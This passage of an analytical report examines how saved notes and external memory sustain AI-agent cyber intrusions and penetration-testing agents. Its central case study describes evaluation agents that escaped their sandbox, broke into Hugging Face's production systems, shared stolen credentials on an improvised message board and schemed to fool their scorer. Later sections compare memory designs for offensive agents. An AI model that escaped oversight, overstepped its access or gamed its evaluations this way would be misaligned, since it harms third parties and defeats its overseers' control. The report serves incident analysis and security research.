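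The affiliates very often did not understand the systems they were robbing. They gave the AI a general goal and let it examine the network, write code and report back, so they can't have remembered much of the detail themselves. This differs from the GTG-1002 case, where operators approved each major step. But a breach that ends within hours doesn't show whether records could supply that detail after a month.

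The affiliates mostly saved what they had stolen, for reuse or sale. They tested credentials before storing them, which removes passwords that a model has invented but not ones that expire a week later. A criminal group tracked as GTG-50020 had a similar rule in one of its workflows, where a finding from its agents went into the running report only after a second test confirmed that the access worked. This check would have caught the non-working credentials that Claude reported to GTG-1002. GTG-50020 also attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, which left little time for entries to go out of date.

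The ShinyHunters affiliates stole an API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations and to continue attacking a nonprofit they had already breached. Neither this period nor the hacktivist's month-long campaign against dozens of targets shows how long a single intrusion lasted or how long a set of notes stayed useful.

### What other companies reported

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the closest parallel to GTG-10007's memory. A suspected China-linked actor used an attack agent against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The actor paired the agent with a separate memory system that kept a lasting record of the systems exposed to attack.

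This memory was a temporal knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as connections between things and records when each fact was true. The design suits a changing network because a new fact can replace an old one without erasing it, so an agent could see that a server has stopped responding. But the database can record a change only after the agent has looked again, so entries can still be out of date. Google doesn't say how long the activity lasted or how accurate the memory was.

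Press coverage of Google's next tracker includes examples that resemble the shorter cases. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reports that criminals used agents to complete a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. CyberInsider describes an intrusion into an organisation's cloud systems in which the attacker combined a coding chatbot with predefined agent instructions, which sound much like GTG-20006's skills. Google draws on Mandiant's investigations as well as its own platforms, so the evidence that attackers reuse written instructions does not come only from Anthropic's users.

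Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, considers Anthropic's threat report more useful than OpenAI's reports because it analyses several campaigns in depth and includes indicators of compromise, which Beaumont had found missing in 2025. Martin also points out that Anthropic gives no overall figures for the misuse it detects. Without them, it is hard to tell whether campaigns with saved memory are rare or Anthropic chose to describe few of them.

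### Records or people

The best evidence that records kept a campaign going comes from GTG-10007. Its reconnaissance built on earlier results, its research continued while the operators were away, and its sessions could resume mid-campaign. Without saved state, someone would have had to supply each new session with information about the relevant targets from a list of 50. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that humans were often overseers rather than hands-on operators. Overseers can't be expected to remember the details of work they haven't done, so those details have to be stored elsewhere.

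People remained involved in all of these campaigns. Anthropic writes that they were heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from those results. Several of the most serious compromises in its report came from operations in which a person directed every step. Agents that attacked victims with minimal supervision did so for "hours or days at a time". Collection, lab research, scanning and token renewal could run unattended for longer, but none of these tasks required an agent to find its way around a company's internal network for weeks.

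Midnight Blizzard's history is also a reason not to give the records too much credit for how long its 2026 operations lasted. Microsoft describes the group's espionage as longstanding and says its objectives rarely change, and it connects some of the group's 2026 methods with operations that began in August 2024. The group had already run operations for many months, so an AI model's notes aren't needed to explain why it did so again.

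The campaigns therefore seem to have lasted so long more because of the people running them than because of the records, though the records help to explain how a small team could pursue so many targets at once. Human spies can easily stay interested in one ministry for half a year, but they would struggle to remember the details of 50 organisations.

A complete change of operators mid-campaign would be a better test. If the new operators had only the saved records and kept the same pace, the records would be the main reason the campaign could continue. Anthropic reports no such change in the 2026 cases. The nearest known example is GTG-1002's transfer of access to other teams in 2025, and nobody has published what those teams did with it.

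## The Hugging Face intrusion: many short-lived agents sharing notes

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 comes closer to such a test, because it had no human operators whose memory could fill gaps in the records. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym, without some of the safeguards in its public products. The agents got out of their test environment, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems to try to cheat on the exercises. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

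Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. OpenAI's technical report from August says the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's September update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, still called this the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found from its models.

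### Five days of recorded actions

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to the company timeline that Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. The first was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

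| Date | Recovered actions | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents share notes and look for ways to cheat |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Agents find and try exposed Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Agents enter the production systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Many agents stop early in the day; others go further in |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Agents copy source code, then lose access |

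In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, as quoted by skybrian, Hugging Face estimates that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. That fits OpenAI's finding that a production worker first returned internal data at 04:38 on 11 July. At least 28% of the recovered actions therefore came before the agents got inside.

Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the 17,600 actions failed. If each action took 1,000 tokens, an illustrative figure, all 17,600 would fill a 1-million-token context window almost 18 times. A record of failures is very useful to an intruder that fails this often.

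### How many agents took part

The fullest account of the notes is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the contents of the shared store the agents used as a message board.

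They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. Those that did were mostly stuck on their exercises. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 exercises, and that these 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises discussed on the board.

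The figure of 1,200 is better supported than that of 700 because it is close to the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI found with a simple text search for use of the board. For the 700, METR asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts and pick out agents that attacked Hugging Face or did work that clearly served the attack. The investigators caught this model making several mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also redact the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

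Hugging Face's first disclosure described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run, but many of the agents ran for several days. OpenAI gave them different budgets, meaning limits on how much work they could do. An agent with a small budget might find something useful just before it ended, and it could leave the finding on the board.

### What one agent left for another

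On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. The next morning, less than half an hour after agents first extracted internal data from a production worker, Hugging Face's own production credentials were on the board too. An agent in a separate run used one to get more credentials and reported that they worked. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent took another from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. These later agents could start from the access others had gained instead of repeating the steps to get it.

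Results passed between runs in the same way. One agent read four files of output that other agents had already collected from Hugging Face's workers, so it didn't have to access the workers itself. Methods spread fastest. After one agent posted a reproduction of the first successful way in, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours.

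Agents also posted some failures on the board. One coordinating agent asked others to report negative results, and on 13 July an agent posted that a Hugging Face token had stopped working. Another agent volunteered for a risky experiment on its own sandbox and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment. METR doesn't estimate how many failures went unreported.

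The clearest handoff came on 9 July, about ten hours after the main board began. A new agent announced that it had the same exercise as the agent that had started the board, but a much larger budget, and asked for full notes. The first agent sent notes on its findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent concluded from them that it didn't need to inspect some source code again. The new agent spent the next two days assigning work to other agents, and hundreds of them joined the projects it organised.

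This handoff may have been easier than one between people or between different models. METR noticed that agents often understood very terse messages immediately, and suggests that they already shared much of the context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar exercises. An outsider could find the same messages almost useless.

### When an agent lost its memory or stopped

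During the evaluation, some sandboxes reset for unexplained reasons, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. METR found one agent puzzling over its own messages, which it did not remember sending. Other agents began to keep backup copies of their notes on the board. METR estimates that, after the agents found the board, they lost 3 to 4% of their activity to resets.

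A bigger loss came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process killed them. The eleven agents that METR ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that day.

The intrusion continued after the mass exit. In OpenAI's timeline, agents collected database credentials from Hugging Face that afternoon and downloaded source code just after midnight, almost a full day after the exit. This is some evidence that the operation didn't depend on its coordinators' memories. It is weaker evidence that the board kept the operation going, since the remaining agents may have been involved from the start and still had their own context to work from. Activity on the board also dropped sharply, which METR attributes to the departures and to the agents having stolen nothing useful.

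A clearer case occurred on 19 July, inside OpenAI's own systems. Agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different internal model, came across key material and code that the earlier agents had left in the shared store. They used these to regain administrator access to the internal service that held the store. Evidently nobody had replaced the key since the earlier agents stole it on 13 July, so what they left behind was still useful six days later to agents that had taken no part in the theft.

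This was a complete change of operators, which the espionage cases lacked, but it happened over six days rather than several weeks. The new agents also needed nothing from the old ones except a way back in. They did not have to continue a half-finished plan or rely on an old map of the victim's network.

### What the July wipe removed

The agents began leaving each other notes before the attack. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a message in the store asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents began finding such notes the next day. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from this first message board. From 26 June they had administrator access to the service and were sharing commands, results and credentials.

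On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's responders to the improvised board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use made the service unavailable, and on 5 July OpenAI took it offline. The company started a fresh copy on 6 July, which it says erased all the messages, and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. By the afternoon of 8 July agents were leaving notes for each other again.

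The wipe deleted everything on the board and the administrator accounts the agents had created. OpenAI also closed the weakness the agents had used to get those accounts. The agents had a new board about 19 hours after the first runs in METR's data began. They regained internet access on 8 July and administrator access, by a different route, on 13 July. Getting from the first note to administrator access took them five days this time, compared with 45 days the first time.

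This comparison is loose because the 45 days include training exercises that had nothing to do with hacking, and the July evaluation ran tens of thousands of agents at once. Outsiders also can't tell what the agents had to rediscover and what they never recovered, because METR saw only one transcript from before the wipe.

METR's transcripts suggest that the July agents rebuilt the board without reading the old one. The agent that started the main board didn't know about a smaller one that others had started about five hours earlier. That agent had been able to write to the store for seven hours before it thought of using the store to ask for help. Other agents then found the messages and immediately understood what they were.

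### Habits in the weights

The July agents may still have learned to share notes during training in May and June. OpenAI says it trained the research model, which drove most of the attack, while the old board and the internet access existed. When the company later reviewed its models' behaviour in training, it found that in rare cases agents had written notes into shared systems as external memory, and that others had read the notes and inferred that they could cooperate. Training then reinforced this behaviour.

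In one of the training runs behind the research model, OpenAI found that the rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly the same throughout, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and thinks the improvised notes developed from that training.

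The wipe removed the notes but probably not the research model's habit of writing and looking for them. This limits what we can learn from the case about fixed weights, because the model had already learned from runs in which other agents left notes. A group like GTG-10007, which rents access to a company's model, can't train that model on its own campaign. Its agents would have whatever habits the company had trained into the model, and would need written notes for everything else.

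Training could have taught the model to look for messages from other agents, but nobody has published evidence that it taught the model any particular password or the layout of any network. The credentials used against Hugging Face came from what the agents found in July. The present evidence suggests that the weights made the agents ready to keep shared notes, but that the agents had to gather the contents themselves.

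It is unclear how much of the readiness came from this particular training. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they used the board too, but Sol may have had similar training. OpenAI found improvised channels in the training of several models and doesn't say whether Sol was one of them. METR mentions similar boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, which suggests that the habit can develop without OpenAI's accident. A direct test would be to run the same exercises with a version of the research model that had not been exposed to the notes in training. However, OpenAI has deactivated the model, and METR couldn't query it even during the investigation.

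### Duplicated work and conflicting actions

So many agents wrote to the board that it soon became hard to read. By the evening of 9 July, about a day after it began, its main list had reached 14 megabytes. At four characters per token, that is around 3.5 million tokens, more than three times what fits in a 1-million-token context window. Agents responded by setting up separate mailboxes. METR thinks two of them came up with this idea independently.

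Other cases of duplicated work were larger. The agent that had received the dossier reported "too many duplicate efforts", and much of its coordination was telling agents which part of a problem to leave to others. Some repetition was useful, because when several agents reproduced a finding, the rest had more reason to trust it.

METR identified 5,855 files sent through the board and found that 1,366 of them, or 23%, were incomplete or corrupted. This is probably an upper limit on what the agents lost, because METR reassembled the files afterwards with methods it describes as imperfect. In some cases the sender seems to have stopped partway through.

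The agents also got in each other's way. They had conventions for claiming tasks, asking others to wait and vetoing plans, and they often followed them. But after one agent asked everyone to wait, another overwrote its shared files. In another case, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that neither wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

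The conventions worked better when an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate with its own copy looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file after hearing no objection. When the first agent returned, it agreed to leave the file alone. The team kept its work because two agents had copies of the file and the board recorded who was in charge of it.

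### A false belief that spread

The agents' most consequential error was about how OpenAI would mark the exercises. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of them. They did not submit these answers because they believed that the scoring system would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended method. OpenAI had no such check. According to METR, an agent could have got full marks by submitting the answer.

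The belief began off the board, when the agents read a paper about ExploitGym and assumed that OpenAI followed it, so many of them might have made the same mistake alone. They then passed it on in their notes as settled. The dossier's author told its successor that the scorer was strict, and agents warned newcomers not to look at the answer to their own exercise, in case seeing it counted against them.

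Much of what followed was based on this mistake. METR believes that most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face consisted of attempts to deceive the imagined scorer, and that the attack itself was mainly a search for information about the scorer. OpenAI's first statement had described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. METR's automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 of them.

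The agents could not easily test this belief, because a run ended when the agent submitted its answer. A few agreed to leave behind automated messages that would reveal how the scoring worked. One message showed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. METR does not describe any message that told the others whether an agent had passed.

The agents were better at correcting mistakes about the resets. Some thought memory shortages caused the resets, but dropped the idea when others reported resets without a shortage. One agent predicted the next wave from very little data and was soon proved wrong, and others said so on the board. A later forecast did more damage, because some agents rushed their experiments to beat a wave that arrived much later than predicted. Still, any agent on the board could see whether a reset had happened, whereas an agent could learn how OpenAI scored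 its answer only by submitting it, and by then it could no longer tell the others.

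## Penetration-testing agents tested with and without an external record

All the agents that attacked Hugging Face could use the message board, so the case can't show how far they would have got without it. Researchers can make that comparison in authorised penetration tests by running the same agent against the same target many times, with and without a record.

Most of these tests use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable program or machine and retrieve a flag. A few use practice networks with several machines. Researchers usually build the agents they test, so many of the favourable results below come from people measuring their own systems.

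### Forgetting and drift

Researchers report two failures in long tests. In context forgetting, the agent stops using facts it found early. *Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the other, intent drift, in which the agent loses its original goal and explores aimlessly and repetitively.

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), Deng, Liu and colleagues examined 200 failed attempts by five systems. They attributed 42% of the failures to missing tools or knowledge and 58% to poor planning or poor handling of state. Context forgetting alone accounted for 18%. Typically, the agent found a password while exploring and no longer had it when it needed to log in. In another 16%, the agent committed too early to one line of attack.

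Better tools fixed a smaller share of the failures on longer tasks. They fixed 68% of failures on web challenges that took one to three steps, but 79% of failures persisted on a practice network of five machines, where an attack took five to ten steps.

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) describe a clear example of drift in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*. Their agent had 50 steps to solve a web challenge, and by step 31 it had found a way past the site's filter. It never used this bypass and instead searched the site's image files one by one for the flag. The researchers call this habit "scholar-like enumeration".

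The discovery was at most 19 steps old when the run ended, so it may well have still been in the context window. A model can therefore have a fact available and still not act on it. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) tested a remedy on tasks outside security. A second agent kept a memory of the work and decided when to remind the first agent. The first agent scored 2.8 points higher on average with these selective reminders than when it was shown the whole memory at every step. The reminders helped when the agent had already seen a fact but had stopped using it.

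Facts also seem to become harder to use as the window fills. Deng and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the window was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full. They recommend using no more than 40%, which is 400,000 tokens in a window of 1 million. The 5,000 facts in the earlier illustration would take up 250,000 of these, leaving 150,000 for everything else.

Deng and colleagues offer an explanation for drift other than forgetting. They argue that the main problem is that agents can't estimate how difficult a task is, so they can't tell how many more steps a line of attack needs. Giving agents an estimate of difficulty reduced the rate of planning and state failures from 58% to 27%. But the estimate depends partly on how often the agent has already failed on that line of attack, so the agent still needs some record of its failures.

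### From a task tree to a planner

PentestGPT, from 2023, kept a written tree of tasks. Each branch was a line of attack, with notes on what had been done and what remained. The language model read and updated this tree as text in its context window, and a person carried out the commands it suggested. The tree kept the plan available to the model, but it took up space in the window and could outgrow it as findings accumulated. The model could also damage the tree while rewriting it.

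VulnBot, from 2025, divided the work among separate agents for exploring the target, scanning it for weaknesses and attacking it. After each phase, it summarised the results in ordinary language for the next agents. The summaries gave each agent less to read, but a fact left out of one might not reach the agents that needed it. Peng and colleagues found that the fixed order of the phases made this worse, because later agents could do little if the exploration had been incomplete.

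Wang, Zhang and colleagues read the logs of VulnBot's failures and found several such losses. In some cases, the flag the agent was looking for appeared in the middle of a long output, but the summary mentioned only that the agent had collected some environment variables. VulnBot also confused its own machine with the target and searched the wrong one. In longer tasks, it repeated finished stages and began to treat flags it had already obtained as doubtful.

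*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents CheckMate, a system that moves the job of keeping track from the language model to a classical planner, a program that reasons by fixed logical rules. The planner holds a list of statements about the target. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can start, and effects, which become true afterwards. For example, logging in to a server might have a working password as its precondition and access to the server as its effect.

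At each step, the planner finds every action that the known facts allow and chooses one. A language model carries out the action and translates the output into new statements, which stay on the planner's list. But if the model misreads a failed login as a success, the planner will choose later actions based on a false statement.

CheckMate's success rate was over 20% higher than Claude Code's, and it used less than half the time and money. The tests used 120 vulnerable programs sampled from a public collection. In the same study, unmodified Claude Code beat every earlier penetration-testing system. This suggests that a capable general agent can make up for a lot of missing structure, although CheckMate's planner still improved the results.

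Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that a classical planner can get stuck on unfamiliar software because it depends on predefined statements and actions. CheckMate reduces this problem by letting the language model revise the effects of actions as more information about the target comes in.

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system tested on larger networks. Its language model chooses broad tasks, such as scanning a network or gaining control of a machine, and specialised programs carry them out. Separate services store information about the network and the access gained so far, which the model can consult when it needs to. Incalmo captured at least one important machine or set of data in 37 of 40 simulated networks, each with 22 to 50 machines. The best earlier system did so in three when using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.

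Better records probably explain only part of that difference. In an analysis of ten of the networks, the best earlier system correctly carried out between 1% and 30% of the necessary tasks, depending on the model. An agent that gets most of its commands wrong will fail even with a perfect memory. Singer and colleagues also ran an ablation study, changing parts of the system to see what each contributed, and found that planning in broad tasks mattered more than the size of the model. Incalmo succeeded in most networks with a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5.

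### Intentest: facts kept apart from intentions

Intentest, the system that Wang, Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps its record as a graph of facts and intentions in a database outside the model. A fact is something the agent has verified by carrying out an action. An intention is a direction to explore, and it must start from one or more facts. When the agent carries out an intention successfully, the result becomes a new fact, which can lead to further intentions.

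For example, the agent might learn that a website's source code has leaked. From this fact it can form the intention to compare the code with the public version of the same program, and any difference it finds is a new fact. In a later session, the agent can then see why it looked at that part of the code. The summaries in Patel's sessions with Claude Code did not link facts and intentions in this way.

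The rule that intentions must start from verified facts also offers some protection against the invented findings that troubled GTG-1002. A password that had never worked should not become a fact, so the agent could not plan around it. Several agents can work from the same graph. Each claims the intention it is working on so that others leave it alone, and the claim expires if the agent stops responding. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had to improvise similar conventions.

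Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared Intentest with five other agents on web application challenges from real capture-the-flag competitions. Every agent used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and had at most 40 rounds per challenge. In each round, the agent reads its context, acts and saves the result. The published percentages correspond to 34 challenges, which the agents solved as follows.

| Agent | Easy (of 11) | Medium (of 11) | Hard (of 12) | Overall |
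|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentest | 11 | 10 | 9 | 88.2% |
| VulnBot | 8 | 4 | 3 | 44.1% |
| Claude Code | 9 | 5 | 0 | 41.2% |
| Pentest-R1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 35.3% |
| PentestGPT | 7 | 3 | 0 | 29.4% |
| PentestAgent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8.8% |

Intentest beat VulnBot, the next best, by about 44 percentage points overall and by 50 on the hard challenges, where it solved nine and VulnBot solved three. The gap on the hard challenges is unlikely to be due to chance, but the sample is small for estimating the size of the advantage.

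Claude Code's zero on the hard challenges is hard to interpret. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to lost context and drift, but some may have come from giving up too soon. Their instructions allowed Claude Code to give up, and on average it stopped after 20.5 of its 40 rounds. Even at 10,000 tokens a round, ten times the figure in the earlier illustration, it would have used only about a fifth of a 1-million-token window.

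### What the Intentest ablation implies

Intentest also has a retrieval component. It searches a library of earlier attacks from public reports and training exercises for patterns that resemble the current situation, then suggests a next step. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran the system with and without this component.

| Solved challenges | Average rounds with retrieval | Average rounds without | Reduction |
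|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 5 | none |
| Medium | 7.2 | 10.8 | about 33% |
| Hard | 9.4 | 18.3 | about 48% |

The agent solved the same challenges with and without retrieval, so suggestions from past attacks only helped it find solutions sooner. In one of the hard cases, the version without retrieval found the leaked source code but failed to connect it with later steps, and scanned many irrelevant pages. The version with retrieval made the connection quickly.

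Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the graph of facts determines whether Intentest can solve a challenge, and that retrieval determines how fast. The result is consistent with the claim about the graph but can't establish it, because both versions kept the graph. They removed advice drawn from other people's attacks, but the agent still had its own record. They explain that removing the graph would mean rebuilding the whole system, so they point instead to VulnBot, which shares plain text and does worse. They call this evidence "corroborating rather than conclusive", since VulnBot also differs in its tools and in how its agents work together.

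The finding that retrieval changed only the speed also depends on the 40-round limit. The hard challenges took 18.3 rounds on average without retrieval, so the agent usually had rounds to spare. With a limit of 15 rounds, some of the slower successes would probably have been failures. In a real intrusion, the attacker's time runs out when the defender notices, so speed alone could decide whether the attacker finishes.

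### Taking the record away

*APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with and without its memory component, a comparison that Intentest's design ruled out. The component kept a short log of the commands the agent had tried and whether each had worked. The agent attacked seven vulnerable services on one practice machine, ten times each. It succeeded in 59 of 70 runs (84%) with the log and 46 of 70 (66%) without it.

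The log recorded which commands had failed, but it did not explain the failures or map the target. The agent still did noticeably better with it, which supports the suspicion that losing track of failed attempts does real harm to an agent's performance. Li and colleagues also tested other kinds of memory, with five runs for each.

| What the agent could consult | Successful runs (of 5) | Duplication rate |
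|---|---|---|
| Short log of commands and outcomes | 5 | 17% |
| Full history of the conversation | 2 | 40% |
| Interpreted results only | 2 | 49% |
| Periodic summaries | 1 | 69% |

The full history contained everything in the log and much more, yet the agent repeated itself more than twice as often with the history as with the log. It had the information but did not use it well. The agent did worst with summaries, which Li and colleagues attribute to the details the summaries left out. Each method had only five runs, so the order of the middle two is not reliable, but the gap between the log and the summaries is large.

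Two problems limit how far the exact figures can be relied on. The agent used GPT-4o, an old model by the standards of 2026. Li and colleagues also report that on one service the log cut the average number of attempts needed to extract the file from 52 to 3, but an average of 52 is hard to reconcile with their statement that they stopped every run after 30 attempts per stage.

Deng and colleagues ran a second test with a newer model, GPT-5.2. They started with a bare agent and added the parts of their own system, PentestGPT v2, one at a time.

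| Version of the agent | Web challenges solved | Practice machines taken over (of 13) | Network machines taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With planning as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The memory component stores machines, services, credentials and open connections outside the context window, and gives the model only the entries relevant to its current task. With it, the agent solved another 8% of the web challenges, more than the 2 to 3 points by which repeated trials varied. The gain of one practice machine is within the normal variation. Deng and colleagues attribute the agent's success on the fourth network machine to its still having the credentials it needed.

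These figures may understate how much a record helps. The planning component already kept a tree of earlier attempts outside the model, so even the version without memory had a partial record. The order in which components were added also matters, because a component added last can improve only on what the others left unsolved.

In the two tests that removed some of the agent's own record, the agent solved fewer tasks. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues removed advice about what to do next, their agent solved the same tasks but more slowly. This makes sense because an agent can often work out the next step again, but it can't log in with a password it no longer has. However, these results come from three systems with three different models, and nobody has tested both kinds of removal on the same system.

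### When simpler agents did as well

Having somewhere to write things down was often not enough. Peng and colleagues examined how their 13 systems used memory. Tinyctfer wrote notes frequently, but its logs show that it read them only twice. Once was in the last round, to summarise the work. The other time, the notes misled it into repeating one kind of attack and wasting a great many tokens. Another system, CHYing, had a tool for recording successful findings, but its developers had not connected it to any agent.

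Other systems recorded information at the wrong moments or discarded it too early. Cruiser checked for important findings only every sixth round, so it missed most of them. H-Pentest compressed its context whenever it passed 6,400 tokens, often before the agent knew which clues mattered. CHYing kept only the latest ten messages and repeated earlier attempts on the harder challenges.

Records helped when the system reliably included them in the model's input. SickHackShark added its important notes to every call, which helped it solve a challenge that required exploiting several weaknesses together. LuaN1ao kept graphs of its tasks and of the reasons behind its conclusions, and came second of the 13 with 83 points, but it sometimes overlooked a useful fact from its early exploration and carried on with unfinished tasks.

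CTFSOLVER got the highest score, 88, with no explicit method for compressing memory. It split each challenge into small jobs and gave them to agents that worked in parallel for a limited number of rounds, so their contexts rarely overflowed. On short tasks, an agent can apparently avoid much of the memory problem by keeping each job short.

General coding agents also did well. With a simple prompt and a terminal, Kimi CLI scored 72 and Claude Code 69, each ahead of nine of the 13 specialised systems. VulnBot scored 27 and PentestGPT 18. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' test, VulnBot instead finished slightly ahead of Claude Code. The two tests used different challenges, models and instructions, so an agent's rank in one test is a poor guide to its rank in another.

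Peng and colleagues also cast doubt on the value of advice from past attacks. When they removed the libraries of outside knowledge from six systems, four improved. LuaN1ao rose from 83 to 90 and Cruiser from 42 to 57, because the libraries had often supplied attacks that didn't suit the target. Intentest's filtering may explain why retrieval helped it, but retrieval clearly doesn't help every system.

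Bouchari and colleagues also found a limit to how much an agent's structure can help. They tested GPT-5 in three agent designs of increasing complexity, running each design three times on 30 web challenges. A single agent solved 19 at least once. The total stayed at 19 when they added an evaluator, which checked each step, and then a planner. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.5, also solved 19. With the older GPT-4.1, the single agent solved only nine, so changing the model made far more difference than changing the design.

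The planner still made the agent more dependable. The number of challenges solved in all three runs rose from 12 with the single agent to 16 with the full design. Average steps fell by 24% and cost by 34%, although each run took longer. All three designs had the same kind of memory, so these gains came from having a plan and having that plan checked. Like Intentest's retrieval, the plan made the agent more efficient but did not widen the range of challenges it could solve.

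The agent with the full design failed 11 challenges. In seven of them, it never identified the weakness, and a better record would not have helped it do so. Memory mattered more in challenges that required the agent to refine one attack over many steps. The growing attack filled the context window, and the agent became inconsistent from one attempt to the next.

Better models may make some of these record-keeping methods unnecessary. Deng and colleagues ran five older systems on web challenges with GPT-4o, and the systems solved 27% to 39% of them. With GPT-5, the range narrowed to 40–49%. They argue that many designs, such as PentestGPT's summaries, mainly made up for small context windows and weak instruction-following. They expect that agents will still need to store state outside the context window, and PentestGPT v2's results with later models support this. With Opus 4.5, it solved up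 to 91% of the web challenges, while the best older system solved 60% with the same model.

### From three hours to two weeks

All of these tests were short. PentestGPT v2 typically spent about three minutes on a web challenge, 42 minutes on a practice machine and 186 minutes on the five-machine network. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes. The median dwell time Mandiant reports, 14 days, is more than 100 times as long as the three-hour network test.

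PentestGPT v2 also took part in a public competition that lasted from May to August 2025. It solved 10 of 13 new machines and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. But each machine was a separate problem, so the agent didn't have to remember its findings over those months.

Intentest's lead over the best other agent grew from two challenges at the easy level to six at the hard level, and planning and state errors made up a larger share of failures in Deng and colleagues' longer attacks. These results suggest that records matter more as tasks get harder, but the tasks were harder mainly because they required more connected steps. The trend may not extend to intrusions that last for weeks or months because the intruder is waiting, since waiting creates different problems from a long chain of reasoning.

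Short tests can also miss the information that an agent loses over many summaries. In a three-hour test, an agent might summarise only once or not at all, so its memory would look almost perfect.

Deng and colleagues list weeks-long operations among the problems they have not solved. Human testers connect findings from separate sessions and know when to be patient. PentestGPT v2's memory preserves state, but Deng and colleagues say it does not address continuity between sessions. They wrote in February 2026, and Anthropic has since described GTG-10007's agents resuming campaigns from saved state. People took part in that group's intrusions, though, while the agents in most of these tests worked alone.

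The targets also stayed the same, which favours the simplest kinds of record. Li and colleagues' log marks each command as a success or a failure so that the agent won't repeat what failed. Avoiding failed commands is nearly always right on an unchanging practice machine, but on a company's network the log would discourage the agent from retrying a login that had failed only because of a temporary fault.

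Intentest has the opposite problem with successes, because its facts cannot change once the agent has verified them. This suits a challenge that stays the same for 40 rounds, but in an intrusion, a password that worked in the first week would remain a verified fact after the company replaced it. An agent using Intentest's graph for months would need dated entries, like those in the temporal graph Google described.

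## Two long tests outside cybersecurity: puzzle games and a simulated shop

A three-hour penetration test reveals little about memory over weeks, and the systems in those tests usually differed in other ways besides how they kept records. Two tests outside security help with these problems. In one, researchers ran the same model on the same puzzle games and changed what it could carry forward from one step to the next. In the other, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for months and accumulates more history than it can read at once.

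### The same model with and without its history

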